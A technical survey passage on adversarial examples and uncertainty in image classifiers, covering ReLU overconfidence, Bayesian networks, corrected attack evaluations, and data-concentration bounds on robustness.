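Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 along almost every straight line out from the origin. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The proof follows αx outwards:

1. As long as no ReLU unit switches on or off, the whole network computes a weighted sum plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, with one such formula in each.
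2. These regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never return to it. Since there are finitely many, the line eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, the score of class k is αs_k + a_k, where s_k and a_k are constants. The class with the largest slope s_k pulls ahead, and its lead grows in proportion to α. The softmax function, which is the many-class version of the logistic function, turns this growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

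For example, in a two-class network whose logit in the last region is 0.5α − 1, p reaches 0.9 at α = 6.4 and 0.999 at α = 15.8. The theorem does not apply to directions in which two classes tie for the largest slope, but these have no volume. It also assumes that no two classes have identical weights in any region, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this assumption.

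Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only moves the high confidence farther from the data. Refusing to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, because confidence is high away from the data, where it should be low.

RBF networks, by contrast, do become unconfident far from the data, and Hein and colleagues derived a bound on how far. For the two one-dimensional RBF networks described earlier, the bound guarantees "don't know" at ε = 0.1 beyond a distance of 0.55 from the training points when β = 10, but only beyond 7.3 when β = 0.1, which is much too far to be useful.

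The theorem about ReLU networks doesn't directly cover images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so α cannot grow without limit. To test confidence within this range, Hein and colleagues first scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. They then moved the scaled images back into the range. The networks were still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of these images for MNIST and 99.9% for CIFAR-10.

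### Training a network to be unsure about noise

The obvious remedy is to include noise in the training data and teach the network to give every class the same probability there. Hein and colleagues tried two versions. The first uses the noise images themselves. The second searches within 0.3 of each noise image, in the max norm, for the image on which the network is most confident, and trains on that one. For CIFAR-10, the average probability of the top class was as follows (with ten classes, 0.1 is the lowest possible value):

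| Training | Noise | Most confident image found near noise | Photographs from CIFAR-100 | Attacked CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.825 | 1.000 | 0.764 | 1.000 |
| With noise | 0.100 | 0.985 | 0.761 | 1.000 |
| With the worst images near noise | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.764 | 0.633 |

All three networks had test errors between 8.4% and 8.9%, so the extra training did not make them less accurate. Training on noise alone did little to lower confidence on images close to that noise. Training on the nearby images where the network was most confident largely solved this, and it also lowered confidence on attacked photographs, although none were used in training.

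The repair has clear limits. The test noise came from the same source as the training noise. The best of the three networks was just as confident as the ordinary network about CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other kinds of object. Scaling up noise could still make every network confident, although the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. These results fit Gal and Smith's argument that nobody can train a network on every point outside the training set.

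### What averaging over weights repairs

A Bayesian network averages the predictions of many networks, so its confidence can also fall when those predictions differ. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed two-class ReLU networks whose weights follow a Gaussian distribution. Making only the last layer's weights random is enough to limit overconfidence far from the data.

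Far out along a line, the inputs to the last layer grow in proportion to α. The average logit therefore grows like mα, but its standard deviation across the members also grows, like sα. Kristiadi and colleagues use the standard approximation

p ≈ σ( average logit / √(1 + (π/8) × variance of the logit) )

where σ is the logistic function. As α grows, the fraction settles at m/(s√(π/8)), or about 1.6m/s. Confidence therefore approaches a limit below 1, whereas a single ReLU network's confidence approaches 1.

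The limit can be far from one half. At great distances almost every member gives one class a probability near 1, so p approaches the share of members that predict class 1. This share is Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If m/s = 2, about 98% of the members predict class 1, and the average stays confident however far away the input is. The network outputs "don't know" at ε = 0.1 only if m/s lies between −1.28 and 1.28. In that case Gal and Smith's mutual-information condition also holds, because the members' individual predictions have almost no entropy and almost all the uncertainty comes from disagreement between members.

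Kristiadi and colleagues give an upper bound that covers all directions at once. For the bound to guarantee "don't know" at ε = 0.1, the length of the average last-layer weight vector must be less than 1.38 times the smallest standard deviation of the weights in any direction. This condition is demanding because the standard deviation is smallest in the direction that the data determine best.

In practice, averaging predictions over a distribution of last-layer weights worked well on distant noise in two-class problems. For each data set, Kristiadi and colleagues chose the two classes that were hardest for a network to distinguish. They fitted the weight distribution with a Laplace approximation and tested the method on noise images multiplied by 100.

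| Data set | Confidence on noise, before → after averaging | Confidence on test images, before → after | Coverage after averaging, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% → 67.5% | 99.9% → 79.4% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.9% → 50.6% | 96.3% → 76.4% | 66% |
| SVHN | 98.8% → 51.2% | 99.4% → 80.7% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100.0% → 53.5% | 94.5% → 66.7% | 42% |

The last column follows from the averages at ε = 0.1. The top class always has a probability of at least 0.5, and a confident answer has more than 0.9, so if the average is 76.4%, at most 66% of answers can be confident. The networks became unsure about noise partly by becoming unsure about valid images. Kristiadi and colleagues could adjust this trade-off through the variance of the prior. They chose the variance by a criterion that rewarded high probabilities for the correct class on valid images and low confidence on noise.

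The theorem covers only two classes, and the results for more classes are mixed. With all ten MNIST digits, averaging over the last layer left the network 99.9% confident on distant noise, while one method of averaging over all the layers reduced this to 55.6%. On CIFAR-10, confidence was lower with averaging over the last layer (17.4%) than over all the layers (61.8%). The theorem also concerns inputs very far from the data, whereas most adversaries change an input so little that it stays close to the data.

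### Synthetic digits with a known density

Testing whether uncertainty rises away from the data requires knowing where the data are, so Gal and Smith made a set of digits whose density they could calculate. They first trained a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of networks, on MNIST. One network compresses each image into a short code, and the other, the decoder, turns codes back into images. Each code had only two numbers, so every image corresponded to a point on a plane.

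They kept the codes of the digits 0, 1 and 4 and placed a small Gaussian bump on each. These bumps sum to a known probability density over the plane. They then drew 5,000 codes from this density and decoded them to make the training images. To find an image's density, they averaged the decoder's probability of producing that image over many codes.

Gal and Smith used HMC to sample a Bayesian version of LeNet, a small image network. They decoded an evenly spaced grid of codes and measured the mutual information, a measure of the network's uncertainty, for each resulting image. It was low where the density was high and rose where the density fell. They describe the correlation as strong but give no coefficient. Every image on the grid came from the decoder, so the test covers only a two-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space and doesn't measure uncertainty in the hundreds of directions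 that leave that surface.

Attacks use those directions. When Gal and Smith attacked an ordinary LeNet, the density of the images fell as they became adversarial, even while they still resembled the originals. They then compared the Bayesian and ordinary networks under an attack that had won a competition in 2017, using random noise of the same size as a control.

| Budget ρ | Network | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise | Average entropy after attack |
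|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Bayesian (HMC) | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | Ordinary | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | Bayesian (HMC) | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | Ordinary | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Against the Bayesian network, the attack did only 4 to 9 percentage points better than noise, compared with 49 to 94 points against the ordinary network. But noise changed the Bayesian network's labels far more often than the ordinary network's. Judging by the entropies, the ordinary network was almost certain of its wrong answers at ρ = 0.2, while the Bayesian network was less certain than at ρ = 0.1. The success rates count every changed label, whether or not the network was confident, so this attack's rate may be lower than 0.32 if only confident changes are counted.

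A better attack might also have done more damage. Gal and Smith drew a new member network for every gradient calculation, so each step followed the gradient of one member. Momentum carried between steps averaged these gradients to some extent, but the attack never directly targeted the average prediction, which determines the network's answer.

HMC is too slow for large networks, so Gal and Smith also tested dropout, which switches off random units. Leaving dropout on after training gives a slightly different network on each run, and the spread of the answers approximates Bayesian uncertainty and takes little compute. On ordinary MNIST, dropout left "holes", areas far from the training data where its mutual information was near zero but HMC's was not.

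These holes make garbage examples easy to find without gradients. An attacker lays a grid over the plane of codes, picks the codes farthest from the training data at which the network is still confident, and decodes them. In 76% of attempts, the network classified the resulting image with a probability above 0.9, compared with 60% for a gradient attack. With only 15 images, the difference could easily be due to chance. Combining several dropout networks closed some of the holes. At ρ = 0.1, an ensemble of four reduced the success rate of the competition-winning attack from 37% to 26%, but at ρ = 0.175 the attack still succeeded 79% of the time.

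### Errors in the earlier evaluations

Feng and colleagues re-examined a 2018 paper by Smith and Gal that used dropout to detect attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. They also re-examined the experiments of Carbone and colleagues and of Bortolussi and colleagues, and a method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021 for making Bayesian networks more robust. In each case they found mistakes in the published code that made the attacks too weak or the defences look too good. They did not re-run the synthetic-digit test, which comes from a different paper.

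All of the evaluations applied softmax twice. A Bayesian network averages probabilities, so its output has already been through softmax, but standard attack software is designed for raw scores and applies softmax again. With ten classes, a completely certain prediction then becomes a probability of 0.23 for the top class and 0.085 for each of the others. This flattens the loss that the attack is meant to increase.

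The cats-and-dogs code had two further errors. Some layers of the network rescale each batch of images by the batch's own statistics, and the code left this rescaling on during testing. The clean, noisy and attacked images went through in separate batches, so the detector could tell them apart by their batch. The code also clipped the pixel values of the noisy images, which ran from 0 to 255, to the range from 0 to 1. This erased most of their content and made the network wrongly confident about them. After Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, uncertainty detected attacked images no better than chance.

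Carbone and colleagues and Bortolussi and colleagues had averaged the members' gradients instead of taking the gradient of the average prediction's loss. Their networks also produced such large scores that the computed gradient came out as zero for many images, which left the attack with no direction to follow. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while constructing the attack and then tested the resulting images on the original network. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and moves back within the budget whenever a step goes too far. On MNIST at ρ = 0.3, accuracy under this attack was:

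| Network | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled with HMC | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational approximation | 93.8% | 0.1% |

A variational approximation replaces the true posterior with a simpler distribution that is easier to fit. In Zhang and colleagues' code, the attack used one randomly chosen member and a step size tens of thousands of times larger than the budget. At ρ = 0.16, their method's accuracy was only 11.4% before the correction and 4.2% after it.

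The corrected attacks do not conflict with the zero-gradient theorem, which concerns an infinite limit.

### Bayesian networks under stronger attacks

Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They compared HMC, dropout and two kinds of variational approximation, one fitted to the distribution of the network's weights and the other to the distribution of the functions it computes. At each of 40 attack steps, they averaged the predictions of ten posterior samples and followed the gradient of the loss computed from that average.

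They also measured whether a network's total entropy could reveal an attack. The test set contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The network refused its most uncertain inputs first, and the score is its average accuracy on the rest as the share refused rises from 0 to 99%. A perfect detector refuses all the attacked images first, so accuracy climbs from 50% to 100% over the first half of the refusals and stays there, for a score of 87.5. Random refusals score 50, and refusing all the clean images first scores 12.5.

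The attack for this test had a second stage. After 40 steps spent changing the answer, it took another 40 to make the network more certain, while staying within the original budget. A separate test mixed digits with clothing pictures, which a digit classifier should refuse, and attacked the clothing pictures to make the network more certain about them. The MNIST results at ρ = 0.3 were:

| Method | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy under attack | Detection score, attacked digits | Detection score, attacked clothing |
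|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% | 60.2 | 47.2 |
| Dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 27.3 | 20.0 |
| Variational, weights | 99.2% | 0.6% | 20.3 | 18.0 |
| Variational, functions | 99.3% | 0.6% | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Ordinary network | 99.3% | 1.1% | | |

The Bayesian networks were no more accurate under attack than the ordinary one. On Fashion-MNIST at ρ = 0.1, the same small networks were 5% to 7% accurate, compared with 8% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 at ρ = 8/255, larger Bayesian networks were 4% to 5% accurate, as was an ordinary network of the same design. Feng and colleagues found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks at smaller budgets either.

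The clothing test bears most directly on the uncertainty condition. Without an attack, all four methods scored about 84, so they could tell clothing from digits well. After the attack, the three methods that need less computation were more confident about most of the clothing pictures, which are garbage examples for a digit classifier, than about most of the real digits.

HMC detected attacks better than the other methods. It scored 60.2 on attacked digits, which is above chance, although Feng and colleagues describe every method as failing and coming close to the minimum score. On Fashion-MNIST its score fell to 41.3, below chance but well above the other methods' 24 to 29. HMC's uncertainty therefore contains some information about attacks, but too little for a reliable defence.

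The HMC results come from a small network with about 100,000 parameters. Feng and colleagues describe training it on 10,000 digits and keeping 100 samples after discarding the first 100. They give a clean accuracy of about 96% for this set-up but 99.3% in their main results, so it isn't clear which configuration produced the main results. A longer run might also approximate the posterior better.

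### What the attacks refute

Feng and colleagues refute the claim that real Bayesian networks are robust simply because they are Bayesian, but they do not refute Gal and Smith's theorem, which is conditional. A network with confident adversarial examples of the kind the theorem excludes must break at least one of its conditions. For the three methods that need less computation than HMC, the clothing test gives clear evidence that the uncertainty condition fails. The evidence is less clear for HMC, because some of its wrong answers may have been unconfident and so would not count under the two-part definition.

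The results weaken Gal and Smith's diagnosis that approximate inference is the main obstacle. HMC is the most faithful inference method available, but its accuracy under attack was only slightly higher than dropout's and lower than the ordinary network's. Its better detection scores suggest that improved inference helps with uncertainty, but the prior and the architecture may also need to change. The favourable figures on synthetic digits, 0.14 and 0.32, have not been tested against the stronger attack. The two HMC experiments also differ in data, number of classes and budgets, so the later one does not establish how the earlier network would have fared.

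Later Bayesian work mostly assumes that networks are vulnerable and designs explicit defences. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, model the attacker as a probability distribution over the altered inputs x′ that could result from an original input x. One of their defences, applied during training, averages each label's probability over the possible attacks on that input. Standard training on attacked images is the special case in which the attack is certain and there is only one network. This defence trains the network on inputs around the training data but does not constrain its predictions far away.

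Their other defence acts when an input arrives. It estimates which original the attacker started from and uses the network's prediction for that original. In the simplest version, the training inputs stand in for all possible originals:

p(x′) ≈ average over ω of Σ w_i p(x_i, ω)

The weight w_i is proportional to the probability that an attack on x_i would produce x′, and the weights add up to 1.

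This simple version can create garbage examples. Suppose the attack model is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the training set is a class-1 point at 0 and a class-0 point at 1. An input at −5 is very improbable as a changed version of either point, but it is about e⁶¹ times more probable for the point at 0 than for the point at 1. The point at 0 therefore gets almost all the weight, and the model confidently answers class 1. The total probability of x′ before scaling the weights is tiny for such an input, so a designer could add a rule to refuse inputs with tiny totals.

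### How much of the input space is confidently classified

The experiments described so far test particular inputs. Salvatore and colleagues instead tried to measure the whole set of images to which a network gives a class probability above 0.9. Gal and Smith's second condition, with ε = 0.1, requires this set to lie within small balls around the enlarged training set.

They sampled this set by adjusting images of uniform random noise until the class probability passed 0.9. Each step raised the log-probability of the class and kept every pixel within its permitted range. They then estimated the dimension of up to a million samples in two ways.

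The first estimate, the participation ratio, describes how evenly the samples vary across directions. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the samples' principal directions, it is

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

This equals 1 if all the variation is in one direction and 3,072 if it is spread evenly over every direction of a CIFAR-10 image. The second estimate is based on the ratio of each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest neighbour. In d dimensions, the share of samples whose ratio exceeds μ is μ^(−d), so the median ratio is about 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500.

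| Estimate | Network's confident set | Photographs of one class |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Two nearest neighbours | at least 500 | about 20 |

The headline comparison of 3,060 with 20 uses one number from each row. The gap is very large in both rows, but neither figure for the network reliably measures its dimension. The neighbour-based estimate was still rising with the logarithm of the sample size at a million samples, so 500 is only a lower bound.

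The participation ratio may mostly reflect the starting noise. A finite sample of perfectly even noise looks slightly uneven, so a million images of uniform noise would give about 3,072/(1 + 0.003072) = 3,063. The same calculation for ImageNet, whose larger photographs have 150,528 numbers each, gives about 131,000. Salvatore and colleagues measured over 130,000 there for an ordinary network. In both cases the samples apparently remained almost as evenly spread as the starting noise.

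That is still strong evidence against the uncertainty condition, because it means the network becomes confident after only a slight change to a random image. The evidence comes from the location of the confident inputs, not from their dimension, since a small ball around a photograph also has all 3,072 dimensions. A uniform noise image typically lies at a Euclidean distance of about 16 or more from any given photograph, roughly nine times the length of the largest perturbation the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows, so small balls around the training data cannot contain the noise image or its immediate surroundings.

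CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions, has a similar problem. Salvatore and colleagues set a similarity threshold well above the usual similarity between a photograph and a simple description. Images above this threshold had a participation ratio of over 135,000 for "a photo of a bedroom", and about the same for a meaningless string of letters.

### Dimension, distance and robustness

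Salvatore and colleagues argue that high dimension itself causes adversarial examples, because a set that extends in almost every direction leaves little room to be far from it. They illustrate this with a solid ellipsoid of dimension d, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. Its average squared distance from a random image is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii.

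The derivation splits the gap between the image and the ellipsoid's centre into two parts. Both points are uniform on the unit cube, so their difference has variance 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6 in every direction. In the D − d directions outside the ellipsoid's space, the whole gap counts, which gives the first term. In the remaining d directions, the typical distance from the centre is √(d/6), and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts.

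For D = 3,072 and radii spread evenly between 6 and 30, R is 19.3. The formula gives a squared distance of 509 at d = 20 and 11 at d = 3,072. The simulation by Salvatore and colleagues gives about 50 at d = 3,072, and the two results differ because the formula replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere. The distance falls sharply in both cases, but a squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7, well above the CIFAR-10 budget of at most 1.74. The ellipsoid therefore illustrates how the distance shrinks as d grows, but it doesn't explain why attacks succeed with such small changes.

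The same trend appeared across 18 real CIFAR-10 networks, where those with higher accuracy under attack had confident sets of lower dimension. The average squared distance from random noise to the set was close to zero for the highest-dimensional sets and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. These distances are upper limits, because the search may have missed closer points. Starting the search from photographs of other classes gave slightly shorter distances but a similar ordering of the networks.

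Part of this relationship may come from the fixed threshold of 0.9. Dividing all of a network's scores by the same constant greater than 1 doesn't change its labels or its accuracy under attack, but fewer inputs then reach 0.9. Robust networks are usually less confident even on photographs they classify correctly, so this alone would tend to make their confident sets smaller. A threshold matched to each network's usual confidence would better separate this effect from the rest of the relationship.

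Dimension also predicts robustness only loosely. One network was 43% accurate under attack, although the participation ratio of its confident set for frogs was 3,016, nearly the same as for a network with no robustness. Another network, with 71% accuracy under attack, had participation ratios of 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses. When Salvatore and colleagues started from noise and raised this network's confidence in each of those three classes, they got recognisable pictures of the animals. For most other networks and classes, the images still looked like noise.

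## How the spread of the data limits any classifier

The failures in the last section are specific to particular networks, and better networks might avoid them. Other limits come from the data and so apply to every classifier. They depend on how far apart the classes lie and how widely each class spreads through the input space.

### Classes that lie far apart

Suppose that inputs of different classes are always at least 2r apart. As the argument about tubes showed, labelling each input by its nearest class is then correct at every distance below r from a valid input. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, showed that this rule can come from a function that changes slowly. For two classes they use the score

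s(x) = (distance from x to class 0 − distance from x to class 1) / 2r

The classifier's output is at least 1 on class 1 and at most −1 on class 0. It changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance, so it has the same sign at any valid input and at every point closer than r to that input.

We convert the score s into an output probability by setting p = (1+s)/2, limited to the range 0 to 1. This model has full coverage, and with ε = 0.1 an adversary has to move an input by more than 1.6r to flip a confident answer. It can still have garbage examples, because p can equal 1 far from all the data.

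Yang and colleagues used the max norm to measure class distances in four image collections. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a selection of ImageNet classes. The last column gives half the smallest distance between training images.

| Data set | Usual budget | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Budget the training images allow |
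|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.09 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images, which were either very noisy or duplicates with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet also had a few such images. The MNIST budget of 0.1 is modest. At the budget of 0.4 used in some tests described earlier, the closest pair of training digits would no longer be far enough apart.

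Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these are distances between samples, and that the underlying classes may be closer together. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs lies within 0.21 of a training photograph of another class, so we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of new photographs do. But this bound covers only distances to the training photographs, and a new photograph of a cat could still be very close to a new photograph of a dog.

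The max norm also makes separation easy, since two images are far apart if they differ strongly in a single pixel. Shifting a sharp edge by one pixel creates such a difference, so two pictures of the same object can be as far apart as pictures of different objects. The measured distances show that the usual perturbation budgets don't make errors unavoidable on these images, but they are of little use for classifying new ones.

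### Why spread-out classes come close together

A classifier could separate bright images from dark ones by whether their average value is above 0.5. If each image has 3,072 independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the averages have a standard deviation of 0.289/√3,072 = 0.0052. Changing every value by little more than one step out of 255 then moves a typical image across the boundary. This change has a Euclidean length of 0.29, while two random images are typically 22.6 apart. The adversary gains by pushing every value in the same direction, as in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues.

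Other boundaries can't do much better in the Euclidean norm. In high dimensions, any set with moderate probability lies close to almost every point, as the cap bound showed for spheres. Shafahi and colleagues proved a version for the unit cube, where every value lies between 0 and 1:

1. Replace each uniform value by a standard normal one with the same rank. Converting back to the cube divides distances by at least √(2π), or about 2.51.
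2. Among all sets with probability one half under the normal distribution, a half-space has the fewest points within any given distance t. Their probability is Φ(t), the cumulative normal distribution at t.
3. Any set that fills at least half the cube therefore has at least a fraction Φ(2.51ρ) of the cube within ρ of it.

A classifier with two or more classes gives at least one class no more than half the cube. The inputs labelled otherwise then fill at least half, so the region where this class is safe from changes of length ρ has a volume of at most 1−Φ(2.51ρ). If the density of the class is nowhere more than U times that of a uniform distribution over the cube, then

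share of the class that is safe ≤ U × (1 − Φ(2.51ρ))

For two classes that each fill half the cube evenly, U = 2:

| Budget ρ (Euclidean) | Largest safe share of at least one class |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21% |
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 1.74 | 0.0013% |

These figures are the same in any number of dimensions, although typical distances in the cube grow with √n. A misprint in an exponent makes the published theorem stronger, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* corrects it. Shafahi and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition, so the bound applies even to a perfect classifier and counts changes that alter the true label.

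The bound is much weaker in the max norm, because a classifier that splits the cube by whether one pixel's value is above 0.5 has only about 6% of each class within 8/255 of its boundary.

Letting a classifier answer "don't know" helps only to a limited extent. By Tramèr's reduction, a model with no confident flips within ρ can be converted into a classifier that never refuses and is robust at ρ/2. For the same two classes at ρ = 1.74, this means that in at least one class, at most 2.9% of inputs can be both confidently correct and safe from confident flips. Gal and Smith's conditions can't avoid this limit, because they allow the distance needed for a flip to be very small.

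The assumption about U is very restrictive in high dimensions. Even if a class is spread evenly over a box that covers 99% of the range of each of 3,072 values, U is about 3 × 10¹³. The bound at ρ = 1.74 is then far above 1 and gives no information.

Classes can occupy a tiny part of the input space and still lie too close to each other to be safe. If two classes each fill half of a smaller cube with sides of 0.5, U is 2^3,073 and the bound for the full cube is useless. But stretching the small cube to full size doubles the effective perturbation budget, and the theorem then shows that almost every input of at least one class is vulnerable.

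### Data from a smooth generator

Instead of making an assumption about the data's density, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator turns a latent code of d independent standard normal numbers into an image. In the simplest case, moving the code by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt, for some constant L.

They use the prediction-change definition and measure robustness in two ways. In-distribution robustness is the distance to the nearest image that the generator can produce and the classifier labels differently. Unconstrained robustness allows any image, so it can't be larger than in-distribution robustness.

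The half-space result, applied to the codes, limits every classifier. If a classifier assigns two labels equally often, at least 2Φ(t)−1 of the images lie within Lt of a generated image with the other label. This bound is 68% at t = 1 and 95% at t = 2. With ten equally common labels, it is 89% at t = 1. A code typically has length √d. If images have the same typical length and L = 1, the distance at t = 2, which is 2L, is 20% of an image's length for d = 100 but only 2% for d = 10,000.

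Restricting the adversary to generated images changes the limit by at most a factor of two, for much the same reason as in Tramèr's reduction. If a classifier has in-distribution robustness t, then giving each input the label of the nearest generated image produces a classifier with unconstrained robustness of at least t/2.

Fawzi and colleagues trained generators with 100-dimensional codes and compared the limits with real networks. The table gives the size of the change that is enough to alter a classifier's label for a quarter of the images, as a fraction of the typical image norm.

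| Data and network | Limit for any classifier | In-distribution | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ordinary | 0.36 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.10 | 0.0059 | 0.0002 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on attacked images | 0.10 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

The limits are between 26 and 500 times the unconstrained robustness of these networks, so they explain little of the networks' fragility. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated limits from MNIST and CIFAR-10 images without using a generator, and in most settings also found a large gap between the limits and the robustness of the best models.

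A generator with a finite L can't produce separated classes. Moving gradually from the code of a cat to the code of a dog produces a continuous series of images, so the two classes must touch somewhere. Only a discontinuous generator can separate them, for example one that uses a different function for each class. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision resists small changes, a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional code can't be an accurate model of natural images.

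### What a robust classifier requires of the data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They call a class concentrated if a set S contains at least 1−δ of its probability but has a volume of at most C·e^(−nρ), where C is a constant. (This differs from "concentration of measure", the usual name for the crowding effect above.)

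They place all inputs in a ball of radius 1 and keep the data far enough from its edge that no permitted change leaves it. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of at most δ under changes of up to ρ. The proof that at least one class is concentrated has three steps:

1. For some class, at least 1−δ of the inputs are safe. Let A be the region that the classifier assigns to this class. An input is safe if the whole ball of radius ρ around it lies in A.
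2. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality states that expanding a set by a ball raises the nth root of its volume by at least the nth root of the ball's volume. Expanding the safe set by ρ gives a set inside A.
3. Since A fits inside the unit ball, it follows that the safe set has at most (1−ρ)ⁿ of A's volume, which is at most e^(−nρ) times that volume.

For n = 3,072 and ρ = 0.05, the safe set fills less than 4 × 10⁻⁶⁹ of A's volume. If the classes are equally common, every class must be concentrated, with a somewhat larger δ.

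This requirement is easy to meet for images. The cube of possible CIFAR-10 images fills less than 10⁻⁹⁶⁰ of the smallest ball around it, so data spread evenly over the cube count as concentrated when C is half the ball's volume. But Shafahi and colleagues' bound shows that no classifier can protect both classes of such data at ρ = 1.74.

Pal and colleagues' sufficient condition, strong concentration, also requires the classes to be separated. Each class must have a set that contains at least 1−δ of its probability mass, and at most γ of that class's mass may lie within 2ρ of the other classes' sets. Some classifier then has an error rate of at most δ+γ under input changes of up to ρ. It assigns a class's label to inputs that are within ρ of that class's set and not within ρ of any other class's set. When δ and γ are zero, this condition is essentially the separation that Yang and colleagues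 assume.

The midpoint argument from the first section shows that separation with exceptions is also necessary. If a classifier is robust at ρ on two inputs of different classes, those inputs must be more than 2ρ apart, or their midpoint would need two labels. Conversely, if the classes are more than 2ρ apart within some subset of the data, nearest-class labelling based on that subset is robust at ρ on all of it. Apart from borderline cases, the best possible robust accuracy is therefore the share of the data in the largest such subset. *Concave Certificates* (2026) gives a related if-and-only-if condition for a given classifier on a finite sample.

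Differences in how the data are spread reconcile the positive and negative results. Discarding three SVHN training images is enough to separate the classes at the usual perturbation budget. Separating two classes that each fill half the unit cube, at a Euclidean budget of 1.74, requires discarding almost all of one class's inputs. Large values of U, which make Shafahi and colleagues' bound uninformative, allow the classes to be separated but don't guarantee it.

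In the covering theorem, one ambiguous digit reduced the permitted budget to zero. Discarding inputs also prevents this. Pal and colleagues give the example of two thin, crossing slabs, one for each class. The classes overlap where the slabs cross, but a classifier can still achieve an error rate of at most 2ρ plus half a slab's thickness.

A classifier can be robust when only one class is compact. In another example from Pal and colleagues, class 1 lies within an angle of 0.1 of one point on a sphere, and class 2 is spread evenly over the rest. They put the decision boundary at the edge of class 1, which leaves many class-1 inputs vulnerable. If the boundary is moved out to an angle of 0.6, changes of up to 0.5 affect no class-1 inputs and, in 100 dimensions, only about one class-2 input in a million, because nearly all of class 2 lies near the equator.

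Applying the condition to real data is harder. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) notes that Pal and colleagues' theorems give no method for verifying strong concentration in practice or for finding the sets it requires.

A robust classifier may also be hard to represent or learn. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that ReLU networks may need to be exponentially large to reach high robust test accuracy, even when a flat boundary separates the classes by a wide margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes problems where enough data would identify a robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm in the broad class that learns only from statistical averages can find it. Yang and colleagues found large gaps between training and test accuracy for three robust training methods. Adding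 dropout narrowed the gaps for two of them.

### Higher resolution and random networks

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, from June 2026, examined whether real image classes are concentrated, using pictures of vegetable seeds, pictures of food and AI-generated images. For each class it drew a box around at least 30,000 images, most of them altered copies, and calculated λ = −ln(volume)/n, where n is the number of dimensions. The typical side of the box is then e^(−λ). For the seeds, average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the typical side shrank from 0.45 to 0.05.

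Even at λ = 0.80, Shafahi and colleagues' bound gives no information unless the mean squared change per value exceeds about 0.25, which is enough to turn any image uniformly grey. Some of the rise in λ comes from sampling. With 30,000 images in 27,648 dimensions, a sample looks thinner than the distribution it is drawn from, and for Gaussian data this alone would add about 0.4. The box around the whole seed collection also shrank, to λ = 2.31, so the classes may still lie close together.

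The same study attacked 192 trained networks of four architectures, each with and without defences. For the most robust network at each resolution, the table gives the change large enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The lengths are calculated from the mean squared changes.

| Images | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | Euclidean length, 64 × 64 | Euclidean length, 400 × 400 |
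|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.00067 | 0.000043 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 0.00032 | 0.000057 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated | 0.000071 | 0.0000031 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

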